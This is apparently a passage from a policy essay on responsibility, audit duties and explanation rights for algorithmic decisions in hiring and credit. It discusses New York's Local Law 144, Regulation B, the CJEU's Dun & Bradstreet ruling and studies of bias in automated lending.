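A later case shows how hard it can be to divide blame. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking while the software was driving and relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash if she had watched the road. They also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and Vasquez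 pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Vasquez had real control, since she could have braked. But the company had given her a job that people do badly: watching a mostly reliable machine for hours and reacting within seconds. A reviewer reading her four-hundredth loan file of the day faces a similar problem. Experiments also suggest that observers overestimate how much the user of a capable system contributed to the result, and therefore blame the user even when trusting the system was the right decision.

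Elish's argument can also excuse too much. Almost everyone in a large organisation can say that someone else had more control. Stephan could have refused to swear to records he hadn't read, and a Cigna doctor could have opened a file. They would have fallen behind and perhaps lost their jobs, which reduces their blame but doesn't remove it.

### Matching responsibility to power

Supporters of named accountability reply that the law can place responsibility on whoever is able to stop the system. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for self-driving cars. The person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while it is driving itself, and the company behind the system answers to the regulator instead. The Act is too new to have a track record, but it assigns responsibility before an accident, when nobody is yet under pressure to find someone to blame.

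Suppose a law named the manager at the credit agency who answers for the rule that matches debts by surname and initial. Blaming her would be fair only if she could suspend the rule without asking the sales director. The law would also have to specify what happens to doubtful debts during the suspension. If the agency must leave them out of people's scores until she is satisfied, the delay costs the agency money. If they stay in, applicants lose loans instead, and her colleagues have little reason to hurry.

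To know what is going wrong, she would also need the right to see complaints, test results and legal advice, including drafts, and a budget to check a sample of files. For people who sign individual decisions, time matters most. At fifteen minutes a file, a reviewer can check about 670 files in a month of 168 hours. If the lender sends her 2,000, she must be allowed to leave the other 1,330 unsigned, and those applicants must not be refused in the meantime. If the lender can punish her for the backlog, she has no real authority to disagree.

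The manager therefore needs protection from dismissal for using her power, and people who withhold staff or information from her should answer for it. Under the Senior Managers Regime, she could defend herself by showing that she asked for resources and was refused, but her employer could still appoint someone who never asks.

Robodebt is the hardest case for this reply. The head of a department has far more power and information than any case reviewer, and the commission found that Campbell had known enough to speak up. Giving a person control makes it fairer to blame her, but it doesn't give her a reason to use that control when her superiors want the savings. Someone whose superiors fear bad loans may instead use her power to stop too often, so she should have to explain refusals and suspensions as well as approvals.

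Lerner and Tetlock's conditions suggest that the explanation should go to somebody outside the organisation. For instance, a regulator could draw ten of a reviewer's files at random each month and ask her how she decided them. If she handles 670 files a month, each has about a 1 in 67 chance of selection, against 1 in 1,000 for someone who signs 10,000. She would know before deciding each file that she might be questioned about it, and at first she wouldn't know the examiner's opinions. Within a year she would probably learn them and might start writing her reasons to please him, so the regulator would need to change examiners from time to time.

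## What do audit and explanation duties add?

A regulator who questions a reviewer about ten of her files learns how she works, but can't tell from ten files whether the lender refuses one group more often than another. An audit duty requires someone to count the outcomes. An explanation duty gives a refused applicant a reason she can check against what she knows about herself. Neither duty bans a technique or requires a human to decide.

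### The four-fifths mark

Suppose an employer's software selects 50 per cent of male applicants and 30 per cent of female applicants for interview. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the ratio for women is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that US federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, which is known as the four-fifths rule. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls this threshold "merely a rule of thumb".

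A ratio of 0.6 can be due to chance. If ten men and ten women apply, and five men and three women get interviews, the ratio is 0.6. An employer that gave everyone the same 40 per cent chance would still produce a gap of two or more interviews about half the time. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, chance is not a believable explanation for the same ratio, but the employer may have a lawful one, for instance that the software tests a skill the job requires.

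A ratio above 0.8 is not strong evidence of fairness either. If a lender approves 96 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another, the ratio is 0.94, yet the lender refuses the second group two and a half times as often. An employer that picked the best men but chose women at random could have a ratio of exactly 1.

The mark also matters less to federal agencies than it used to, because the president ordered them in April 2025 to give disparate impact cases low priority, but rejected applicants can still sue.

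### New York's Local Law 144

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses a covered tool to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it every year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined. The employer has to post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

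The law bans only the use of a tool without a recent audit. An employer may keep using software with an impact ratio of 0.3 if it publishes the figure, though it then risks a discrimination suit. The law doesn't require a human decision-maker. Notices must tell applicants they can ask for another selection process, but the employer needn't offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. The drafters relied on publicity instead, expecting applicants to avoid employers with bad results and employers to buy fairer software.

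The law covers software only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, software does this when the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way. For example, the law applies to an employer that gives the score 40 per cent of the weight, the interview 35 and experience 25. If the employer swaps the first two weights, the law no longer applies, even though the same software ranks the same people.

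Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, and outsiders can't see the weights. A company can therefore avoid the audit by giving people a larger role on paper, much as a European lender can avoid Article 22 by adding a reviewer.

### 391 employers

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright and colleagues report that the search and a follow-up survey produced 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

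The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, or may have decided that theirs falls outside the rules. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or may have put the report where the students couldn't find it. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that people outside the company can't tell whether a missing report is lawful. The sample was also mostly firms that hire Cornell graduates, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

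Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, so the audit duty had the effect of a ban for that employer.

The published audits looked reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to keep it private. A discrimination case can cost much more than a fine of $1,500 a day, which adds up to $547,500 a year. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law is reducing or increasing discrimination.

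### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, posted by 31 organisations. In this larger set, 53 per cent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because a single low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53 per cent, and the earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each.

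Many ratios were unreliable because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose 45 of the 100 women in an audit advanced and the men's rate was 50 per cent, giving a ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the ratio would be 0.6 if none of them advanced (45 out of 150, or 30 per cent) and 1.27 if they all did. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published ratios and found that 70 per cent could have been below 0.8, though they acknowledge that this is an unlikely extreme. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the share falls to 28 per cent.

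The choice of metric can also hide a gap between groups. For scoring software, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose two equally large groups have the same spread of scores, but their averages are a quarter of a standard deviation apart. About 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 5 per cent of all candidates, it interviews 6.3 per cent of the first group and 3.7 per cent of the second, a ratio of 0.6.

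An employer may also post an audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring, because the rules let auditors pool several employers' results. Where there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. In at least one case, they took applicants' scores from a random number generator, so the audit could not show how the tool treats anyone.

Some of these faults come from careless drafting, and a better law could fix them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send each audit to the agency, which would keep all of them on one public page. This would stop employers from overwriting last year's results, but it wouldn't reveal which employers failed to do a required audit.

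### The city's enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waits for complaints, but few applicants can complain if they don't know that software rejected them. In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller published a review of the department's first two years of enforcing the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". When his auditors phoned the city's helpline with questions about hiring software, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department.

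The department found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. City officials had not used their own workbook for such checks or consulted the city's technology office.

The department agreed to most of the recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations could matter most, because an official who watches a recruiter at work may see how much the recruiter relies on the score. The law was still in force in August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt (2026), writing for employers, described the Comptroller's findings as significant enforcement gaps.

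New York's experience is therefore mainly evidence about a weak audit duty, one that requires no particular result and carries little chance of a penalty. It doesn't show whether audits work when a regulator has access to the software and the power to demand changes.

### Testing software and testing people

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein make the case for stronger audits in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). They argue that software can make discrimination easier to detect than it is in human decisions. A manager who turns down a woman may say, and believe, that she was a poor fit, and nobody can rerun his decision with a man's name on the application.

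An investigator with access to hiring software can do this for 10,000 applications in an afternoon. Agan and Starr had to send employers about 15,000 invented applications to measure a similar effect in people. The investigator can also check what the software was trained to predict. If the developer trained it on managers' past ratings, it may have learned the managers' prejudices, and sales figures might be a fairer target. She can then retrain it on sales figures and see who would have got the job.

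The argument depends on records, because an investigator has little to test if the company has deleted the training data or keeps changing the model. Kleinberg and colleagues accept this and want the law to require companies to keep the necessary records. Local Law 144 falls far short of that requirement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law's rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

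Changing the name on an application doesn't catch all discrimination, either. If software marks people down for a gap in employment, it may reject mothers who took time off while treating "John" and "Joan" alike, so the investigator also has to compare outcomes between groups. Where a person makes the final decision, an audit of the software covers only part of the process. The professionals in the European Commission's experiment often ignored the model, so its impact ratio would have been a poor guide to the impact ratio of their decisions.

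### Simple models or audited ones

Some people would rather forbid models that nobody can fully understand. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) is one of the few papers that formally compare such a restriction with an audit.

In their model, a lender builds a score to predict repayment as accurately as possible. A regulator also wants accuracy, but she has a second goal, such as a smaller gap between racial groups. She can't take in the lender's whole scoring model, so she sees only a summary of how the predictions vary with a few chosen features of the applicants.

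She can allow only simple models that use those few features, so that she understands and controls everything, or she can allow any model and set what the summary must look like. In the second case, the lender obeys her on the features in the summary and does as it likes with the rest.

Suppose the lender's best model adds 10 points to a homeowner's predicted chance of repayment, but the regulator wants it to add only 6 because minority applicants are less likely to own homes. Half of all applicants own homes, home ownership is unrelated to missed payments, and the regulator and lender agree on how much missed payments should count. If the audit summary covers only missed payments and the average score, the lender will still add 10 points for homeowners. Because the average is fixed, each homeowner's score will be 2 points higher than the regulator wants, and everyone else's will be 2 points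 lower. She should still choose the audit over allowing only a simple model based on missed payments, because that model would ignore home ownership and put every score 3 points away from what she wants.

If she instead wants home ownership to add only 2 points, she should restrict the lender to the simple model, because the audited model is then 4 points off for everyone and the simple model is only 1 point off.

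The general result has the same form. Let *L* be the prediction the lender prefers, *R* the one the regulator prefers, and *x·b* the best fit that the chosen features *x* allow. The audit is better for the regulator if

average of (*L* − *R* − *x·b*)² < average of (*R* − *x·b*)²

where *b* is chosen separately on each side to make the average as small as possible. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary misses. The right side is the part of the regulator's own ideal that a simple model can't express. Simplicity wins only when the disagreement is large or hard to summarise, or when a simple model loses little.

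The regulator can do better still by choosing the right features. In the example, a summary that covers home ownership lets her set its effect at 6 points, which leaves no error. Blattner and colleagues show that she should pick the features that account for the disagreement, whereas many explanation tools pick those that account for most of the score overall. If she is worried about race, she should pick the features that best predict an applicant's race, even if they do little to predict repayment.

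They tested this on about 300,000 American credit files from people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex models could use 518 variables and the simple ones five. An applicant got credit if the model predicted at least an 85 per cent chance of repayment.

| Model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Gap in average score (points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.6 | 10.1 | 0.093 |
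| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.110 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.114 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.103 |

The gaps are between majority (white) and minority applicants, and the error is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. The targeted audit almost eliminated the gap in approvals and made the predictions about 10 per cent less accurate than the lender's own. The simple models were 18 to 22 per cent less accurate and left a larger gap in approvals. But minority applicants still scored 4 points lower on average under the targeted audit, so a lender that used another cut-off, or charged more for lower scores, might treat the groups differently.

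In a second test, the regulator worries about a recession. Blattner and colleagues report that audited complex models again left both the regulator and the lender better off. Their figures support this when the alternative is the simple model the regulator would choose, but a lender free to choose its own simple model would prefer that to the audit.

The assumptions favour the audit. The regulator is assumed to know how applicants' features relate to repayment and exactly what she wants the summary to look like. The lender reports its model honestly and then uses the same one, whereas a real lender might adjust its model to pass or replace it later. The researchers also had to guess people's race from names and addresses, and they had repayment data only for people who had obtained a card. For the recession test, they added 50,000 rejected applicants and assumed that all would default in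 bad times and repay in good ones.

Even so, the result is a good argument against requiring simple models merely because they are easy to inspect. It isn't evidence for audits like New York's. The regulator in the paper sets the result that the lender must achieve, so her audit restricts the lender's model, whereas New York only asks for the figures. The comparison also doesn't bear on banning scores altogether, because loan officers would then decide, and the paper doesn't model them.

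### The adverse action notice

Audits look for patterns and can miss an error in one applicant's file, such as a misfiled phone bill. American credit law gives the applicant a way to find it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give its reasons in a written adverse action notice. The WBK Firm's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements* quotes the rule that the statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". The duty applies whether a person or a machine decided, so a lender can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer. It doesn't limit what software the lender may use.

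Lenders usually take the reasons from a standard list. FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, uses code 40 for "Derogatory public record or collection filed". If the phone company had passed the stranger's bill to a debt collector, the applicant might see this reason on her notice, but it wouldn't identify the debt. American law therefore also requires the lender to name the credit agency that supplied the report, and to tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes.

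With a simple points system, the lender can rank the reasons by how many points each took off her score. A complex model may have no such ranking. Suppose she would score 73 with a long credit history and no unpaid bill. A short history or an unpaid bill alone would lower her score by 2 points, but both together would lower it by 19, to 54. Shapley values, a popular method of dividing up a prediction, assign half of the 19 points to each problem, so the notice would list the two as equally important. That is a fair account of the model, but only the bill is a mistake she can correct today, and correcting it would raise her score to 71.

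Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, objects that such methods only approximate what a complex model does and may be wrong. He would limit fully automated decisions to models simple enough to explain, and would not automate predictions about people's future choices, such as whether they will repay a loan. This turns the explanation duty into a technique ban. Blattner and colleagues' results suggest how much such a ban could reduce accuracy. The ban may also be more than the applicant needs, because she can spot a stranger's debt listed as hers without understanding the model.

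In the circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer credit, said lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify any. On that reading, a lender that can't explain a model can't lawfully use it to refuse people. The CFPB added in a circular the following year that lenders can't just tick the nearest reason on a sample form if the real reason is something else.

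The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and a court could read them as the bureau did in 2022. But lenders no longer have guidance from the bureau that complexity doesn't excuse them from this requirement.

The same list includes a 2021 opinion in which the bureau said that credit agencies break their legal duty to take reasonable care over accuracy when they match records to people by name alone. In effect, the opinion banned a technique much like the matching rule in the refused loan. Withdrawing the opinion did not make the practice lawful, but an applicant who sues now has to make the argument without it.

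### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

European law requires companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision, but doesn't specify how much they must reveal. The CJEU ruled on this question in February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, usually known by the name of the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of the agency's automated credit assessment. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator. An Austrian court had already found that the agency gave the customer too little information, but the parties still disagreed about what it had to disclose.

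The CJEU held that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The agency must describe the procedure and principles by which it used the customer's data but need not hand over the algorithm, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains. A page of formulas would not be enough, because few customers could use it.

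The court suggested that a company might tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For the woman with the score of 54, the ideal explanation would be "Without the unpaid phone bill, your score would have been 71." But the agency could also truthfully say that she would have passed if she had earned €400 more a month. She might then look for a better job instead of disputing the bill. The judgment gives her a good argument that leaving out the bill prevents her from challenging the decision, but she would first have to suspect that something was missing.

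SCHUFA had refused to reveal its weights because they were trade secrets. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must now take the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). This makes it harder for companies to use secrecy to avoid explaining anything, but it may add months to a dispute over a €10 contract.

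Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the ruling as building on SCHUFA, which had treated a score as a decision when others draw strongly on it. Together, the two rulings place the duty to explain on the agency that knows how the score works. But the duty applies only when the decision is solely automated. If the lender can show that a person took a real part in the decision and didn't draw strongly on the score, the applicant loses this right to an explanation.

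### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act closes part of that gap. It gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right applies even when a person is involved in the decision, so a lender can't avoid explaining a refusal by having an employee sign it. Douglas notes that the organisation must explain the system's role and the "main elements" of the decision.

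The duty falls on whoever uses the system, here the lender rather than the credit agency. This is more useful to an applicant, because the lender knows whether income or the score was decisive and can reverse the refusal. But a lender that bought the score may know only that it was 54. It could truthfully explain that the score was the main element without telling her anything about the phone bill. She would then have to ask the agency under the GDPR.

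Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation but not to a new decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide that right. It depends on the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

### Do explanations help?

An explanation can help a reviewer catch a mistake, but it can also persuade her that the machine is right. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), using tasks such as judging the tone of reviews and answering law school admission test questions. People who saw explanations accepted the AI's answers more often, whether or not the answers were correct.

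Showing people the whole model doesn't necessarily help either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Those who could see a simple model's workings predicted its output better but were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspect the extra detail distracted these participants. This weakens the case for simple models as an aid to human review, although a regulator with more time might use the same detail well.

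An explanation can also mislead people while describing a model's output accurately. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *"How do I fool you?"*, built a bail model that used race and gender. They produced explanations that matched its predictions closely but mentioned only features correlated with race and gender. People with legal training were much more willing to trust the model after seeing these explanations than after seeing ones that named race and gender. A reviewer enforcing a ban on using race could therefore approve a model that breaks it.

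The results are better when an explanation makes the answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people followed fewer wrong answers if the AI highlighted its route, because they could see where it went through a wall. Similarly, if a reason code names an entry in a credit file, a reviewer can open the entry and see whether the date of birth matches. She has nothing to check if she is told only that payment history contributed 9.5 points.

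Experiments on the people affected mostly measure their opinions. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people an imaginary loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight or a way to contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a way to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight made no detectable difference. This is some evidence that people don't value a human's involvement for its own sake, although they may react differently when they are actually refused a loan.

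An explanation can make applicants feel informed without helping them get a wrong refusal reversed. A lender could test whether more detailed explanations help. It would send half of its refused applicants the usual reason code and the other half the name, date and amount of the debt that counted most against them, then compare how many in each group get a mistake corrected.

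## How has credit regulation combined the two approaches?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to explain why they refuse credit, and it also limits how they make those decisions. It bans some inputs and sets a statistical standard for scores that use an applicant's age, but it does not require a person to take part in the decision. The European Union also bans some inputs, but its new consumer credit law relies on human review rather than a statistical standard.

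### The American choice

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 mainly because of how loan officers treated women. Banks often ignored part of a working wife's income or refused to lend to a divorced woman, so the Act banned discrimination by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to discrimination by race, colour, religion, national origin, age or receipt of public assistance income.

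Credit scoring was spreading at the time. A finance company would give applicants points for owning a home, having a telephone or staying in one job, and lend to anyone with enough points. Critics, including the marketing professor Noel Capon in 1982, objected that a factor could count against someone just because it correlated with missed payments, even if nobody could say why. Critics also worried that a postcode could stand in for race, and in 1979 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on a bill to stop lenders from scoring people by where they lived. Supporters of scoring replied that loan officers had hunches about neighbourhoods too, and that a lender could at least check a score against its repayment records.

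Congress left credit scoring legal and never passed the postcode bill. According to the trade publication BankersOnline, the drafters of Regulation B in the mid-1970s needed a rule that treated applicants fairly and still supported sound lending. They banned certain inputs and carefully defined a good scoring system.

The Federal Reserve (2010) told Congress that lenders may not use a scoring system that considers race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The CFPB's (2014) official interpretations apply the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to every method of judging credit, so a loan officer may not consider these traits either. These rules are therefore technique bans. Age is the exception, and its rules are stricter for loan officers than for scoring systems.

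### When a score may count age

Regulation B lets a lender use age to predict repayment only in an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system. The definition, which the legal database Lexaris reproduces, has four conditions:

- The developer must have compared creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who applied for credit reasonably recently.
- The purpose must be to judge creditworthiness in the lender's legitimate business interest, such as reducing bad debts.
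- The developer must have used accepted statistical methods to build and validate the system.
- The lender must revalidate it from time to time and adjust it if its predictions get worse.

A lender may buy the scoring system from another company, but once it has enough borrowers of its own, it must check that the score works for those borrowers.

Regulation B treats everything else as a "judgmental" system. BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* explains that this includes software that fails the test. A lender may still use such software as long as it doesn't score age.

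Suppose a lender's records show that borrowers aged 45 to 61 repay most reliably. The middle column of this table shows how many points each age group would get based on the data alone.

| Age | Points the data support | Points a validated score may give |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 4 | 4 |
| 30–44 | 10 | 10 |
| 45–61 | 16 | 16 |
| 62 and over | 12 | At least 16 |

The law requires lenders to treat people aged 62 and over at least as well as the most favoured younger group, whatever the data show. But a 25-year-old can be refused a loan because a scoring system gave him 4 points for his age instead of 16. A loan officer who refused the same man out of a belief that young people are unreliable would break the law, even if that belief came from the same records as the scoring system. The officer may consider age only to work out something else relevant to the loan, such as whether a woman of 63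 will have enough income after she retires to finish paying off a ten-year loan.

Congress thus trusted a tested method more than a person. The reason is plausible, since nobody checks a loan officer's beliefs about young people against the results. But the standard sets no minimum accuracy, and it covers how well a score predicts across many applicants, not whether each applicant's file is correct. If a credit agency put strangers' debts into 2 per cent of its files, a score could still predict well for the other 98 per cent and pass. The woman with the stranger's phone bill would have to find the mistake herself, with help from the lender's notice.

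The distinction between human judgment and credit scoring has also become less clear. A Federal Reserve report to Congress notes that many judgmental systems use a statistical credit score as one of their factors.

### The end of the effects test

Regulation B also used to address disparate impact. From 1977 it stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", under which a neutral rule could be unlawful because of its results. For example, a lender might have refused everyone who had lived at their address for less than two years, excluding 10 per cent of white applicants and 25 per cent of Black applicants. It would have had to show a legitimate business need for the rule, and it could still have lost if another check, such as rent payments, predicted repayment equally well with a smaller gap between the two groups.

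The CFPB proposed removing this test in November 2025. The proposal drew about 64,500 comments, according to HousingWire, but the bureau hardly changed it. The bureau published the final rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July (Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). GRIP's *CFPB rejects disparate impact theory* reports that the bureau also deleted the effects-test language from its official comment on scoring systems.

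The bureau holds that the Act doesn't authorise disparate impact claims. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the consumer law group NCLC, objects that this contradicts fifty years of decisions by Congress, courts and regulators, including the bureau itself under three administrations. Courts interpret the Act for themselves, so an applicant can still argue that it covers disparate impact, but she can no longer cite the regulation in support.

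The changes to Regulation B probably have little immediate effect on supervision. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) says the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Such evidence is hard to find in scoring software, because a model can produce a racial gap that nobody intended.

Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the change will probably matter most for credit cards, personal loans and car loans, though some states, such as New Jersey, have their own disparate impact rules. In a state without such rules, a lender making personal loans must still leave race out of the score, but federal regulators may no longer ask whether the results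 differ by race.

### Do automated lenders treat groups more equally?

If regulators don't check the results, applicants depend more on how software and loan officers behave. Researchers have studied this in loan pricing, loan approval and application processing.

For prices, *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) relies on the fact that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, take over the risk of default on many American mortgages. They charge the lender for this according to the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. If two borrowers in the same category pay different interest rates, the lender's exposure to default can't explain the difference.

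Black and Latino borrowers paid more for mortgages than other borrowers with equivalent risk. This cost them over $450 million a year, including on mortgages that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures. For Fannie and Freddie loans, the gap was similar at fintech lenders, which take applications online and rely on algorithms, and at other lenders. Fintech lenders had a smaller gap than other lenders for FHA mortgages from 2009 to 2015 and for FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

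People often cite a more favourable result from the 2019 working version, in which the gap was 40 per cent smaller at fintech lenders. The extra interest in that version was 0.079 percentage points for house purchases, or about $200 a year on a $250,000 loan. The paper suggested that lenders charge more where borrowers have few alternatives or are less likely to compare offers, which software can do without knowing anyone's race. The extra interest may overstate the cost to borrowers, since Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo found in 2021 that minority borrowers with FHA loans paid higher rates but lower upfront charges, and the two differences roughly cancelled out.

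The 2019 version found a larger difference in approvals. According to NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, lenders who met applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6 per cent more often than other applicants, while algorithmic lenders rejected both groups at the same rate.

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used better data on approvals, including confidential information on applicants' finances and the recommendations of automated underwriting software that isn't given applicants' race. Minority applicants had lower credit scores and more debt on average, and the software recommended approving a smaller share of them. These differences explained all but 1 to 2 percentage points of the gap in refusals. Risks missing from the data explained at least part of the rest.

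If loan officers always followed the software, the racial gap in refusals would therefore shrink only slightly, because the software also refuses more minority applicants. An input ban permits the remaining gap. The effects test was the part of Regulation B that could have required a lender to justify it.

Automation made a much larger difference in processing emergency loans during the pandemic. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, studied the Paycheck Protection Program, in which private lenders made loans that the federal government fully guaranteed. Lenders lost nothing if a firm defaulted, but they had far more applications than they could process and had to choose which firms to serve.

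Black-owned firms received 26.5 per cent of fintech lenders' loans, but only 3.3 per cent of small banks' loans. These lenders may have attracted different customers, so the researchers also looked at small banks that automated their processing partway through the programme. Black-owned firms' share of these banks' loans rose by 6 percentage points, from 4.4 per cent, relative to similar banks that did not automate. After adjusting for loan size and type of firm, the rise was 4.3 points.

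Another test came from an online marketplace that sent about 280,000 applications to lenders almost at random. Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than similar firms to get a loan if their application went to a conventional lender, but no less likely if it went to an automated fintech lender. Some of this difference between lenders came from the automated lenders' lower costs, which made small loans worthwhile. But the difference was also larger in places with more hostility towards Black people, which suggests that automation removed some opportunities to discriminate.

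The banks in the study automated paperwork, such as checking payrolls, and nobody had to predict repayment. The researchers inferred most owners' race from names and locations. The study is good evidence that discretion over whom to serve first can hurt minority applicants, but it doesn't show that a credit score would treat them better.

### Adding discretion to a score

Unlike these studies, *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) changed how much discretion lenders had while keeping the score the same. The randomised experiment involved 428 companies that sold goods to other firms on credit and subscribed to Credit2B, a service that predicts whether a customer will pay on time and recommends how much to lend.

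In November 2018 the researchers gave about half the companies a slider on the screen. It started at the recommended credit limit, and lenders could move it up or down if they had information about the customer that the model lacked. The other companies saw only the recommendation.

The lenders with sliders departed 18 per cent further from the recommendations than the others did. They lent about the same amount in total, but made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases. Over the next two months, the share of their lending that customers failed to pay on time fell by 13 per cent more than in the other group.

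The improvement came almost entirely from private firms without social media accounts, about which the model had little information. Extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms with such accounts, and it made late payment worse among customers that several suppliers competed for. Orders also rose more at the companies with sliders, so some may have accepted more risk to win business. The published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), reports the same overall improvement in credit risk and sales.

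The experiment compares more discretion with less, because companies without the slider could also ignore the model. Before the experiment, their lending differed from its recommendations by 62 per cent on average. Two months is also too short to observe many serious defaults, and most of the measured late payments were less than a month overdue. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

A randomised experiment in car lending had the opposite result. *Rise of the Machines* reports that loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2 per cent more profit and had a 6.8 per cent lower default rate than loans approved by people. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones. The gap was also wider where employees had more reason to put their own interests before the lender's.

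People therefore did better than the machine on hard cases in one experiment and worse in the other, probably because they had different information. A supplier deals with its customers every month and may hear that a big order is coming, whereas someone approving car loans mostly sees what is in the application. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern at a company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers added more profit to the AI's recommendations when they used information that is hard to put into a form, and less when their incentives conflicted with the company's.

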